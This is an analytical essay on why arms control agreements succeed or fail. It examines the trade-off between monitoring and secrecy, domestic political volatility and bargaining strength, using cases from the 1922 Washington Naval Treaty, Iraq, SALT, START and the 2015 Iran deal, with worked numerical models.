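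If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in, which raises the chance of detection. But the deal must then also leave B at least as well off as it would be if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly, and A at least as well off as it would be if it attacked using what the inspectors had learned. The more the inspectors learn, the more tempting an attack becomes, and beyond a certain point no division of the benefits will satisfy both states.

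To continue the example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 10 in the long run. A conflict would destroy 1 and leave A with 5 and B with 4. Once armed, B could expect 9. On its own, A can detect 10% of failed attempts. Inspectors can raise that figure, but each ten percentage points they add also shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

| | Mild trade-off | Severe trade-off |
|---|---|---|
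| Shift from B to A for each ten points of detection | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Least detection that deters B from cheating | 23% | 39% |
| Most detection that B can safely allow | 46% | 22% |
| Is a deal possible? | Yes | No |

In the mild case, any level of detection between 23% and 46% allows a deal. In the severe case no level does, so the two states go without a deal that would have saved them both money. A needs a higher level of detection in the severe case because inspections leave B weaker, and a weaker B has more to gain from arming.

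In this model, if inspections revealed no militarily useful information, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This would hold even if B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly, because with good enough monitoring A would learn of the arming immediately and be no worse off than without a deal.

This strong result depends on strong assumptions. Both states know every number in the model, and neither has a legislature to persuade. A never receives a false alarm, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain. The model shows that the trade-off is enough to block a deal that both sides want. Because it leaves out disagreement about the danger and opposition at home, it cannot show that either matters less than the trade-off.

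### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have been better off with a deal in which Iraq disarmed, proved it and avoided invasion.

American intelligence could not supply the proof alone. Iraq had concealed the progress of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. But thorough inspection would have put Saddam in danger. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that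 concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman, citing research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

In principle, an outside body can solve the problem by telling each side only whether the other is complying. The United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to do roughly that. This works only if both sides trust the outside body to report cheating and keep everything else secret, and after the CIA infiltrated the inspections, Iraq had good reason not to trust the inspectors.

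Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspection and there would have been no war. The claim about inspection is well supported. The claim about war is less certain, because it assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was satisfied about the weapons, and Washington was trying hard to remove him. Saddam's fear of inspectors also came as much from American intentions as from the nature of the weapons.

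### Battleships in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is a better test, because the governments that agreed to limit battleships also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but didn't agree on any. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, invited the main naval powers to a conference in November 1921, and five of them signed the treaty the following February. The text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), sets separate limits on each navy's capital ships (battleships and other large, heavily gunned warships) and aircraft carriers.

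| Tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The ratio for capital ships was 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons, and the US Navy had wanted to allow it five. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions nobody could start building one for ten years. The United States kept 18 of its existing capital ships, the British Empire 22 and Japan 10, and they had to scrap nearly all the others, finished or not. These three also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, excluding Hawaii.

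The treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and limited only the size of each ship (10,000 tons) and its guns (8 inches). The navies soon began a new race in cruisers. The treaty did not limit armies or air forces, and it provided for no inspectors. Governments only had to tell one another the names, dimensions and construction dates of replacement ships.

One explanation for the treaty is money. One aim listed in the preamble is reducing "the burdens of competition in armament". The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah led opposition to President Harding's naval ambitions, in Congress and across the country, from people who did not want to continue the wartime build-up. Japan also had a military reason. According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the navy minister,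 Katō Tomosaburō, saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet.

Saving money explains why governments wanted a treaty, but not why they limited battleships rather than armies or air forces, which also cost money. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments chose battleships because they could count them without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for establishing the number of ships, and the French and Americans also thought battleships hard to hide. Limits on aircraft and armies would have been harder to monitor, because a factory could switch from civilian to military aircraft and conscription allowed a country to expand its army quickly.

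Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it was relying on secrecy. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried more about France's reaction than an enemy's, since France was counting on a British promise to defend it against Germany.

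Coe and Vaynman also found little support in the records for the idea that governments had singled out battleships as offensive weapons. In later talks, each country described the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and negotiators never agreed on a definition.

Ease of monitoring explains well why ships were limited rather than aircraft, but not why some types of ship were limited before others. The Admiralty expected to hear before long if anyone was building "a battleship or a submarine", so it could probably have policed a limit on submarines in 1922. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 did limit submarines, destroyers and cruisers, again without inspectors. These ships were not noticeably easier to count than they had been in 1922, but the navies had since spent several years racing to build cruisers.

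Monitoring also does not explain why governments agreed to limit battleships in 1922. Battleships were just as visible before 1914, when Britain and Germany raced to build them and never agreed on a limit. Most plausibly, cost made governments want limits, and monitoring narrowed down which limits they could trust.

Outside observers also missed some cheating. The Admiralty knew that spies would overlook small excesses in tonnage and thought these unimportant, but some ships went well over the limit. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, mentions extensive cheating and describes Japan's Mogami class as probably the worst case.

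### The Cold War

The CIA described the trade-off in a 1951 estimate on disarmament proposals. It noted that more thorough inspection would leave less room for Soviet concealment but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". For most of the Cold War the United States asked for more inspection and the Soviet Union for less, as one would expect when the more secretive country had more to lose. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect, but it did not accept them on its own territory until the late 1980s.

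Coe and Vaynman compare two attempts to limit long-range weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately disliked them too. The SALT I agreements of 1972 had no inspections, because by then satellites could monitor compliance. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. This is good evidence that monitoring shaped what the superpowers agreed to limit.

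It is weaker evidence about why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 and not in 1964. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States, so it had much less reason to object to a freeze.

Talks can also appear to fail over inspection when the real reason is that one side never wanted the deal. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and that the United States would then hold the moral high ground.

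The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Better monitoring would have saved only some of that spending. Coe and Vaynman claim only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of all failures to control arms.

### Counting treaties by oversight

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four groups by how parties check compliance. The data come from Uppsala University, whose list is shorter than Vaynman's catalogue of about 225. In the strictest group, an independent body has the right to verify what states say. In the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. In the third, states can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The last and largest group,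 with nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

Wan and colleagues call this a fragile political choice. It could also mean that some agreements do not need inspectors, because rivals can see violations from outside. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations. The categories are also fairly loose, since SALT is counted as having independent inspection, although the superpowers checked compliance themselves by satellite.

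There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. Monitoring technology did not get worse after 2000. Better satellites might have reduced the need for inspectors, but the Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification at all. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements require mutual trust at a moment when both sides are very vulnerable, and that this moment passed.

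Coe and Vaynman would dispute the part about trust, since in their model good monitoring makes trust unnecessary. But the monitored state must still believe that its rival will not exploit what inspectors find, which is easier when relations are good. The trade-off may therefore have become more severe after the 1990s without any change in the weapons or the sensors. If so, political relations explain a good part of what Coe and Vaynman attribute to monitoring.

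### Weapons with civilian uses

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and people often blame this for the difficulty of controlling arms. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the difficulty depends on how easily an observer can distinguish the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Widespread use matters because inspectors will see a great deal besides the weapon.

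They scored 24 technologies on both features. Some technologies changed over time, which made 29 cases.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970) | Inspections are risky, but outside observation often suffices (warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements need close inspection, but states can tolerate it (nuclear and chemical technology) | The "dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970) |

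The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement that emerged in the dead zone, and it has no means of verification. In 1991 the United States opposed adding inspections to it, mainly to protect its own biodefence programme.

Satellites are the most persuasive case because they moved from one group to another. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident it could distinguish a scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore needed no verification provisions. By the late 1970s spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle, and American officials struggled to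 find a way to prove it was not a weapon. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration rejected inspection because disclosing information about satellites could create "an unacceptable risk".

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plants can make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. But the technology is fairly isolated from everything else, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they mentioned no wider military risk. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman point out that a deal with complete access might have been too dangerous for Iran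 to accept.

Vaynman and Volpe also give a different reason for the success of SALT, which is that the rockets had changed as well as the satellites that photographed them. In 1962 American intelligence reported that Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites, so analysts could easily tell them apart. The two explanations are compatible, since a satellite can verify a limit only if the banned object looks different from permitted ones.

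The dead zone is the boldest part of the theory, and it rests on five cases. The predictions for the two mixed groups are much looser. Few outcomes would contradict them, because they allow for success through careful design and for failure when nobody finds a suitable design. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well.

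### Whether secrecy is itself political

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the trade-off depends on what each government thinks it must keep secret, and that governments change their minds about this. Early Soviet leaders feared that openness would help an attacker and make their own citizens doubt the Soviet system. In the mid-1980s a new leadership decided it needed less secrecy, which made inspections easier to accept. A government can also change its mind about how much monitoring it needs, as both superpowers did after joint experiments in measuring nuclear tests.

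The earlier cases fit this objection rather well. Saddam was protecting his own life and rule as much as his country's defences. British ministers wanted to hide a shortage of supplies from a friendly government. A different Iraqi ruler, or a cabinet willing to pay for more ammunition, would have had less to fear from the same inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman instead see quarrels within the United States over arms control mainly as disagreements about whether the government would catch Soviet cheating in time. Without the trade-off, the two superpowers could have accepted as much inspection as the most suspicious faction demanded. That would have satisfied hawks whose real objection was to the monitoring, but not those who opposed any treaty with Moscow, who could always have asked for more. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains the Uppsala database, calls domestic politics "the binding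 constraint", because someone at home has to be willing to accept the burdens of keeping an agreement.

Like ripeness, this argument risks being circular. If the severity of the trade-off is defined by what governments believed at the time, researchers can explain any refusal of inspectors by saying that the government must have feared them. Vaynman and Volpe largely avoid this by scoring the technology instead of the government's fears. Researchers could also list, before talks begin, the secrets that inspectors would come across at each site and how much they would matter in a war. If a government refuses inspection even where inspectors would find no such secrets, the trade-off does not explain its refusal.

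## The view that political change at home opens the way

A government that is sure its rival will cheat has no reason to sign an agreement, whatever its terms. Political change in the rival country may make the government less sure. Vaynman argues that political volatility in one country, such as a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest, makes arms control more likely because others find that country's future policy harder to predict. Other governments usually cannot tell at the time whether the change is for the better, but in Vaynman's account the possibility of a different policy is enough. Her main case is the 1987 missile treaty, which each superpower signed while in doubt about the other.

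Political scientists more often treat uncertainty as a cause of war and an obstacle to cooperation. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, observes that policymakers have long used arms control to reduce uncertainty, but that uncertainty also affects its negotiators. The more familiar view is that hostility has to ease before an agreement is possible. NIPP repeats a quip by the strategist Colin Gray: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" If Vaynman is right, rivals can reach an agreement while they are still hostile and neither trusts the other to keep it.

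She uses "uncertainty" in a narrow sense. A state is most uncertain when it thinks its rival is equally likely to have strong or weak incentives to violate a deal. A state that puts the chance of strong incentives at 90% or 10% is fairly confident. Volatility moves that estimate toward 50%, but usually not past it, so a state that thought its rival probably had strong incentives still thinks so, though with less confidence.

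### Hedging and risking

The kind of agreement that follows political change at home depends on what the states previously expected of each other. States that expect each other to cooperate can show restraint informally and avoid the burden of monitoring. When politics in one of them becomes unsettled, they hedge by formalizing the arrangement and exchanging a little information, such as reports on their own forces. States that expect each other to cheat start with no agreement. When a rival becomes less predictable, they may risk a deal, but only with monitoring intrusive enough to guard against the cheating they still fear.

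Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies and costs the state 20 if the rival cheats unnoticed. If the state catches the cheating in time, it ends the deal and comes out even. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will cheat, *d* the chance that monitoring catches it, and *m* the cost of monitoring. The deal's expected value is then

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*(1 − *d*) − *m*

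| Chance that the rival will cheat | Informal restraint (*d* = 0, *m* = 0) | Light monitoring (*d* = 60%, *m* = 1.5) | Intrusive monitoring (*d* = 95%, *m* = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 50% | −5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | −17 | −7.7 | −3.4 |

If a state sees a 90% chance that its rival will cheat, every kind of deal is worse than none. When the estimate falls to 50%, the value of an intrusively monitored deal rises from −3.4 to 1, so the state should sign one. A lightly monitored deal would still be a mistake. For states on good terms, informal restraint is best at 10%, and a formal deal with light monitoring is best once the estimate rises to 25%.

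On these numbers, an ordinary change of leader may also not be enough to make a deal possible between bitter enemies. The intrusive deal is worthwhile only if the risk of cheating is below about 59%. Suppose the new leader is equally likely to continue the old policy, with a 90% risk of cheating, or to be a complete unknown, with a 50% risk. The overall risk is then 70%, which is still too high for a deal. It falls below 59% only if the chance of a complete unknown is more than about three in four.

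Similarly, the idea that hedging states choose light monitoring depends on their estimates moving only part of the way. If a coup next door raised a friendly state's estimate from 10% to 50%, that state would want inspectors too.

The table also describes only one of the two states. Unrest in country B makes country A less sure about B, but doesn't directly change B's opinion of A. If B was refusing an agreement because it thought A would cheat, unrest in B helps only if it also changes what B's government wants.

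Vaynman's example of hedging is the Lahore Declaration of February 1999, in which India and Pakistan promised, among other things, to notify each other of missile tests. Their relations had improved modestly in the 1990s, and both had recently changed prime ministers. But the two countries had fought three wars, so they are hard to describe as former cooperators. Both had also tested nuclear weapons the previous May, which gave them another reason to want rules. Within months they were fighting again, at Kargil in Kashmir.

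### The statistical test

Political change is so common that case studies alone cannot show that it matters. If each of two states changes its leader or cabinet in one year out of four, at least one will do so in 44% of years and in 68% of two-year periods. A historian who looks for political change shortly before a treaty will usually find some. Testing the theory requires comparing volatile periods with stable ones, including all those in which nobody signed an agreement.

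In her 2014 doctoral dissertation, Vaynman studied how political volatility at home affects agreements between adversaries, using her own data on agreements from 1816 to 2007. She measured volatility by leadership change (a new chief executive or a change in the cabinet) and by public unrest (demonstrations, riots or strikes). She then estimated how each affected the odds that a pair of states would sign an agreement and the amount of monitoring in it.

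In the 2026 book, Vaynman calls the collection the Adversarial Agreements Dataset. She uses two states' voting records at the United Nations to judge what they expected of each other beforehand. She also considers other influences on agreement, including the balance of power, nuclear weapons, past agreements, military disputes and the ability to watch a rival by satellite.

According to the dissertation's abstract, both kinds of volatility made an agreement more likely after controlling for other determinants, and their effect on monitoring depended on the earlier relationship, as the theory predicts. The abstract gives no sizes or margins of error for these effects, so it supports the direction the theory predicts but doesn't show how much the effects matter in practice.

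Arms control agreements are so rare that one remains unlikely even when political volatility makes it more probable. If a pair of rivals has a 1% chance of signing one in a quiet year, and volatility doubles the odds, the chance in a volatile year is only about 2%. A diplomat who had read the study should prepare for a possible agreement when a rival's government falls, but should still not expect one.

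Two features of the data make any result of this kind hard to interpret. First, many states can sign the same treaty, so the pairs of states in the data do not all represent separate decisions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty alone accounts for more than 18,000 pairs. Second, the data include terms imposed after wars. Defeat often brings down a government and lets the victors disarm the country, as happened to Germany in 1918 and 1919. A study could then find volatility followed by an agreement, even though the victors had not become less certain about anything.

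### Iran from 2009 to 2015

One case in Vaynman's book is the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The case is useful because Iran had two episodes of political change, and only one led to a lasting bargain.

In June 2009 huge crowds protested against the official result of the presidential election, which gave Mahmoud Ahmadinejad a second term. That October Iranian negotiators provisionally accepted a fuel swap, under which Iran would send most of its enriched uranium abroad and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Politicians of all kinds attacked the plan at home, including Mir Hossein Mousavi, the candidate whose supporters had protested in June, and Iran backed out. The unrest made a deal harder for Iran's government to accept, though it may have made one look more possible from abroad.

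In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator, as president. Foreign governments disagreed about what his election meant. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called him a wolf in sheep's clothing, and Ayatollah Khamenei, who made the final decisions on nuclear policy, was still supreme leader. Iran and six world powers nevertheless reached an interim agreement that November and a full agreement in July 2015. This fits the risking path well, because the American government still thought Iran might cheat but accepted a deal that relied heavily on inspectors.

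Other things had changed besides Rouhani's election. Sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports by 2013, so Iran was losing far more by having no deal. American and Iranian officials had also begun meeting secretly in Oman before he was elected. Most plausibly, sanctions gave Iran a reason to bargain, and Rouhani's election made other governments readier to believe that a bargain might hold.

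### When governments want a deal and cannot get it home

Vaynman is mainly concerned with how one country's politics looks from another, but politics can also block a deal from inside. Miller (1984) argues in *Politics over Promise* that domestic obstacles had regularly defeated otherwise possible arms control in the previous twenty-five years. The field's founding theorists, writing around 1961, had worried about whether arms control could be useful, whether anyone could monitor it and whether the Soviet Union would negotiate seriously. They had paid little attention to how a president would build a winning coalition for it.

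Miller's examples are American. President Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests, but he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and did not think the Senate would approve a complete ban without their support. In 1963 he settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests. In the SALT I talks, President Nixon and Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on putting several warheads on one missile, partly because the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed it.

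The account of SALT I is disputed. Kissinger blamed the Soviet Union for preventing serious discussion of multiple warheads, but Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, concluded that his own side had not been willing to negotiate seriously. If Kissinger was right, a more flexible Pentagon would have made no difference.

SALT II is Miller's clearest example. Three presidents worked on it, and Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 strategic missile launchers and bombers, with the limit later falling to 2,250. In November the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended it by nine votes to six, a smaller share than the two-thirds it would need in the full Senate. The treaty was therefore already in trouble when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its chances the following month, though nobody can know how the Senate would have voted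 without the invasion.

Later events support Miller. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but as president he largely kept to its limits until 1986, and so did the Soviet Union. Both governments evidently found the limits tolerable, but the treaty lacked the consent of the 67 senators needed for ratification.

Miller acknowledges that domestic obstacles also protect the United States from bad agreements. The essay covers the Soviet side only briefly, because outsiders knew little about it, but mentions a private Soviet claim that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to secure an outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in 1974. The claim may have been a bargaining tactic, but even a leader who faced no real elections might need to win over generals and colleagues.

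Some leaders find it easier than others to overcome opposition at home. The saying goes that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse such a committed anti-communist of weakness. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) finds some truth in this. Dovish presidents face a credibility gap when they argue for arms reductions, since people expect them to favour reductions anyway. They can close it by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, but they have to make concessions to get it. Carter approved a large new missile, the MX, days before he signed SALT II. Barack Obama promised more money for nuclear weapons facilities while the Senate was considering New START, which it then approved. A dove can therefore have to concede more at home than a hawk would for a deal on the same terms.

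The domestic barrier to agreements may also have risen since the Cold War. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* attributes the collapse of the old treaty system to new technologies, rivalries among more than two powers, and domestic politics "that punish compromise". In such conditions, a new leader abroad could make a deal attractive to an American president without making it any more acceptable to the Senate.

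### How the predictions differ from those of the cost view

Political volatility mainly makes a deal look less risky, because undetected cheating seems less likely. If agreement comes when inaction becomes too expensive or dangerous, military budgets or fears of disaster should climb before a treaty, even if the same people stay in office. In Vaynman's view, an agreement can follow political change while budgets and fears stay level.

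Her theory also predicts the form of the agreement, which the cost view does not. If two bitter enemies signed a deal with almost no monitoring just after a coup in one of them, that would be evidence against her theory. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 seems to support it, because the treaty lacked verification and was signed when relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good and both countries had new presidents.

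Unrest is a poor way to tell the two views apart, because people often riot over prices or taxes, and a government that must spend more on food has less for weapons. Egypt had food riots in 1977, two years before its peace treaty with Israel. Vaynman treats them as a source of volatility, but they were also a sign that Egypt could not easily afford the conflict. A leader's death from natural causes is a better test because it is unrelated to the cost of an arms race. Soviet leaders died in November 1982 and February 1984, and neither succession led to a treaty. The next succession, in March 1985, brought Mikhail Gorbachev to power.

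Vaynman distinguishes Gorbachev's rise from the earlier successions. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that political change helps make agreements possible even when nobody knows its direction. If only some successions count as the relevant kind of change, researchers need a way to identify them that does not depend on whether a treaty followed.

A new government may also want different things. *Ending the Korean War*, an article in the Belfer Center's *International Security*, argues that wars become deadlocked and that a shift in a governing coalition is a major way to create terms both sides can accept. Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953, Stalin died in March, and the armistice came in July. If the new leaders were more willing to stop fighting, that could explain the agreement without any increase in uncertainty. The two explanations have different implications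 when a new leader is as hostile as the old one. Vaynman's theory implies that even such leaders should reach more agreements in their early years, before their rivals understand them.

### Whether volatility can also destroy agreements

By the logic of the table, political change at home can also end a deal. A lightly monitored deal is worth 4 to a state that sees a 25% chance of cheating. If a coup raises that chance to 50%, the deal is worth −0.5, and the state should leave unless it can get closer monitoring. The same kind of shock that leads enemies to sign a deal could therefore lead friendlier states to leave one. An intrusively monitored deal signed when the chance of cheating was 50% is also at risk, because it is worth −3.4 once the state learns that the new leader almost certainly means to cheat.

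Vaynman's statistical tests concern which agreements states sign and how much monitoring those agreements include, so they do not settle how volatility affects agreements already in force. The Iran deal shows one way volatility can end an agreement. In 2018 the United States withdrew under a new president, Donald Trump, who had always opposed the deal, and his decision did not depend on any change in Iran.

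How Obama got the deal past Congress had made this easier. Because the deal was not a treaty, it survived in September 2015 with the support of only 42 senators. In *The Leftovers*, Ratner contrasts treaties, which new administrations are supposed to respect because they have the force of law, with less formal deals, where the obligation is less clear. The difference is smaller than it sounds, since George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

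Even the prospect of a new government can affect talks. *Shadow of the Polls* (2018) models negotiations in which one government may lose an election before the talks end, and any agreement it signs becomes the starting point for its successor. The threat of replacement can help the talks or make them fail. For example, a foreign government has reason to settle now if it expects a tougher successor, and to wait if it expects an easier one.

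A change of government set back SALT II long before the treaty reached the Senate. In March 1977, two months after taking office, Carter's administration proposed much deeper cuts than those Brezhnev had accepted at Vladivostok in 1974, and Moscow refused. The two governments took another two years to reach a treaty, and its final ceiling was only about 6% below the Vladivostok one.

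## The view that bargaining strength decides

On the bargaining view, whether rivals agree, and on what terms, depends on how well each could manage without a treaty. When Moscow rejected Carter's deeper cuts in 1977, for example, it evidently thought it could do better by waiting. Supporters of this view make three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a government accepts limits when it badly wants to stop a rival's weapons programme. The second is that the stronger side uses treaties to lock in its lead. The third is that rivals hostile enough to need a treaty cannot get one. The third claim fits poorly with the first, because a hostile rival that gives up missiles to stop a new weapon has reached an agreement despite its hostility.

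### Bargaining chips

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds, or threatens to build, in order to trade it away. It makes going without a treaty more expensive for the rival. In the earlier cost example, state B would sign only if the yearly chance of a disaster was above 4.4%. Suppose state A starts a new weapon that B would have to spend 10 a year to counter, and the treaty would stop that weapon. The treaty now saves B 20 a year instead of 10, and B's threshold falls to 2.4%.

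A must also be willing to give the weapon up. If A comes to value keeping it at 15 a year, A's threshold rises from 1% to 4%. The danger must then be almost as high as before for the two states to reach a treaty.

The rival therefore has to believe that A will build the weapon without a deal and abandon it with one. An official who wants the weapon for its own sake can also call it a bargaining chip to win over doubtful legislators, so the label is poor evidence of what a government intends. Supporters of the view that bargaining strength decides often cite NATO's missile deployments before the 1987 treaty. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is an earlier test, and the American side is well documented.

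### Treaties that lock in an advantage

Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that seeking an advantage through arms control is not simply cynical. If some states are more likely than others to start wars, a treaty that keeps them weaker may help keep the peace. During the Cold War, American leaders privately judged proposals by how much each side would gain relative to the other.

The other side's reasons for signing are less obvious. Maurer collects several possible ones. A government may be naive about the terms, its leader may need a success at home, or each side may expect the future to favour it. The two sides may also gain different things. In 1922, for example, the American promise not to fortify bases in the western Pacific left Japan stronger in its own region despite its smaller fleet.

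Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, finds the same search for advantage behind START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic forces. Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, a balance in which neither side has much reason to strike first or pursue an arms race. Moscow thought this required limits on accurate new American weapons and on Reagan's planned missile defences. Washington thought it mainly required cuts in the Soviet Union's large land-based missiles. The treaty came much closer to the American view. By an American estimate, land-based missiles carried 75% of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980 but only 24% of American ones, so limits on these missiles hurt the Soviet Union far more.

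START I did not limit missile defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* records that Moscow merely declared it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START.

Cameron's account is persuasive about the terms of START I but explains less about its timing. Washington had wanted similar terms for most of the 1980s, so something else must have made Moscow accept them by 1991. An unequal treaty can also be better for the weaker side than no treaty. Without START, the Soviet Union would have faced American forces with even fewer limits on them.

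### Holding out for better terms

Bargaining can also delay a treaty that both sides want. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there are almost always several possible treaties, and states have to choose one before they can enforce it. Each may hold out for the version it prefers, even though both lose without a treaty. The longer a treaty would last, the more its terms are worth, so expecting a treaty to last can make it harder to reach.

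Suppose a treaty would produce gains of 10 a year for states A and B to divide. One draft gives 8 to A and 2 to B, and the other reverses the shares. Until they agree, each state loses 5 a year. A can concede now, or hold out for a year and concede then if B has not. Holding out leaves A 7 worse off in that year, because it loses 5 and misses the 2 it would have received. If B concedes, A gets 6 more in every later year than it would have by conceding.

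If the weapons will matter for only three years, A should hold out only if it thinks there is more than a 58% chance that B will give way. If they will matter for thirty years, a chance of just over 4% is enough. B faces the same choice, so both may hold out.

Larger losses without a treaty shorten the wait for one but may not end it. If each state lost 15 a year instead of 5, a 10% chance would still justify holding out in the thirty-year case.

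Fearon also derives the average length of such a standoff when neither side gives way at the start:

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

Here *x* is A's share of the gains under the treaty it prefers, and *y* is its share under the other. The two states' yearly losses without a treaty, as fractions of the yearly gains, are *c*₁ and *c*₂, and *r* is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. In the example, *x* is 0.8 and *y* is 0.2.

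| Discount rate | Average delay if each state loses 5 a year | Average delay if each state loses 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 5% | 8.6 years | 3.5 years |

Leaders who care more about the future wait longer. The model probably exaggerates the delay, because it allows only two treaties and real negotiators can usually compromise. Fearon acknowledges that if both sides knew each other's minds and could offer any compromise, they would normally settle at once. Because they lack that knowledge, a government may have to hold out to prove that it can. In this account, the more powerful state is the one that loses less without an agreement.

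Fearon thinks this explains much of the failure of arms control in the 1950s. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He concluded that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues from the same record that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine. The two readings are hard to tell apart, because a government holding out for terms its rival will never accept behaves like a government that wants no treaty.

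A deadline can end the waiting if negotiators believe it will hold. Fearon takes his examples from world trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, countries made their main concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass.

The fear of looking eager can also keep talks from starting. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that officials who ask for arms control invite demands in other disputes. A Russian official who wanted to revive arms control would have to overcome colleagues who preferred to save it for bargaining over Ukraine. Pressure from other countries can help a little, because neither rival then has to ask first.

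### How the ABM Treaty came about

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was deploying an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles, and the United States was developing its own. President Johnson wanted to avoid an ABM race, which would be expensive and might make both sides build more missiles to get through each other's defences.

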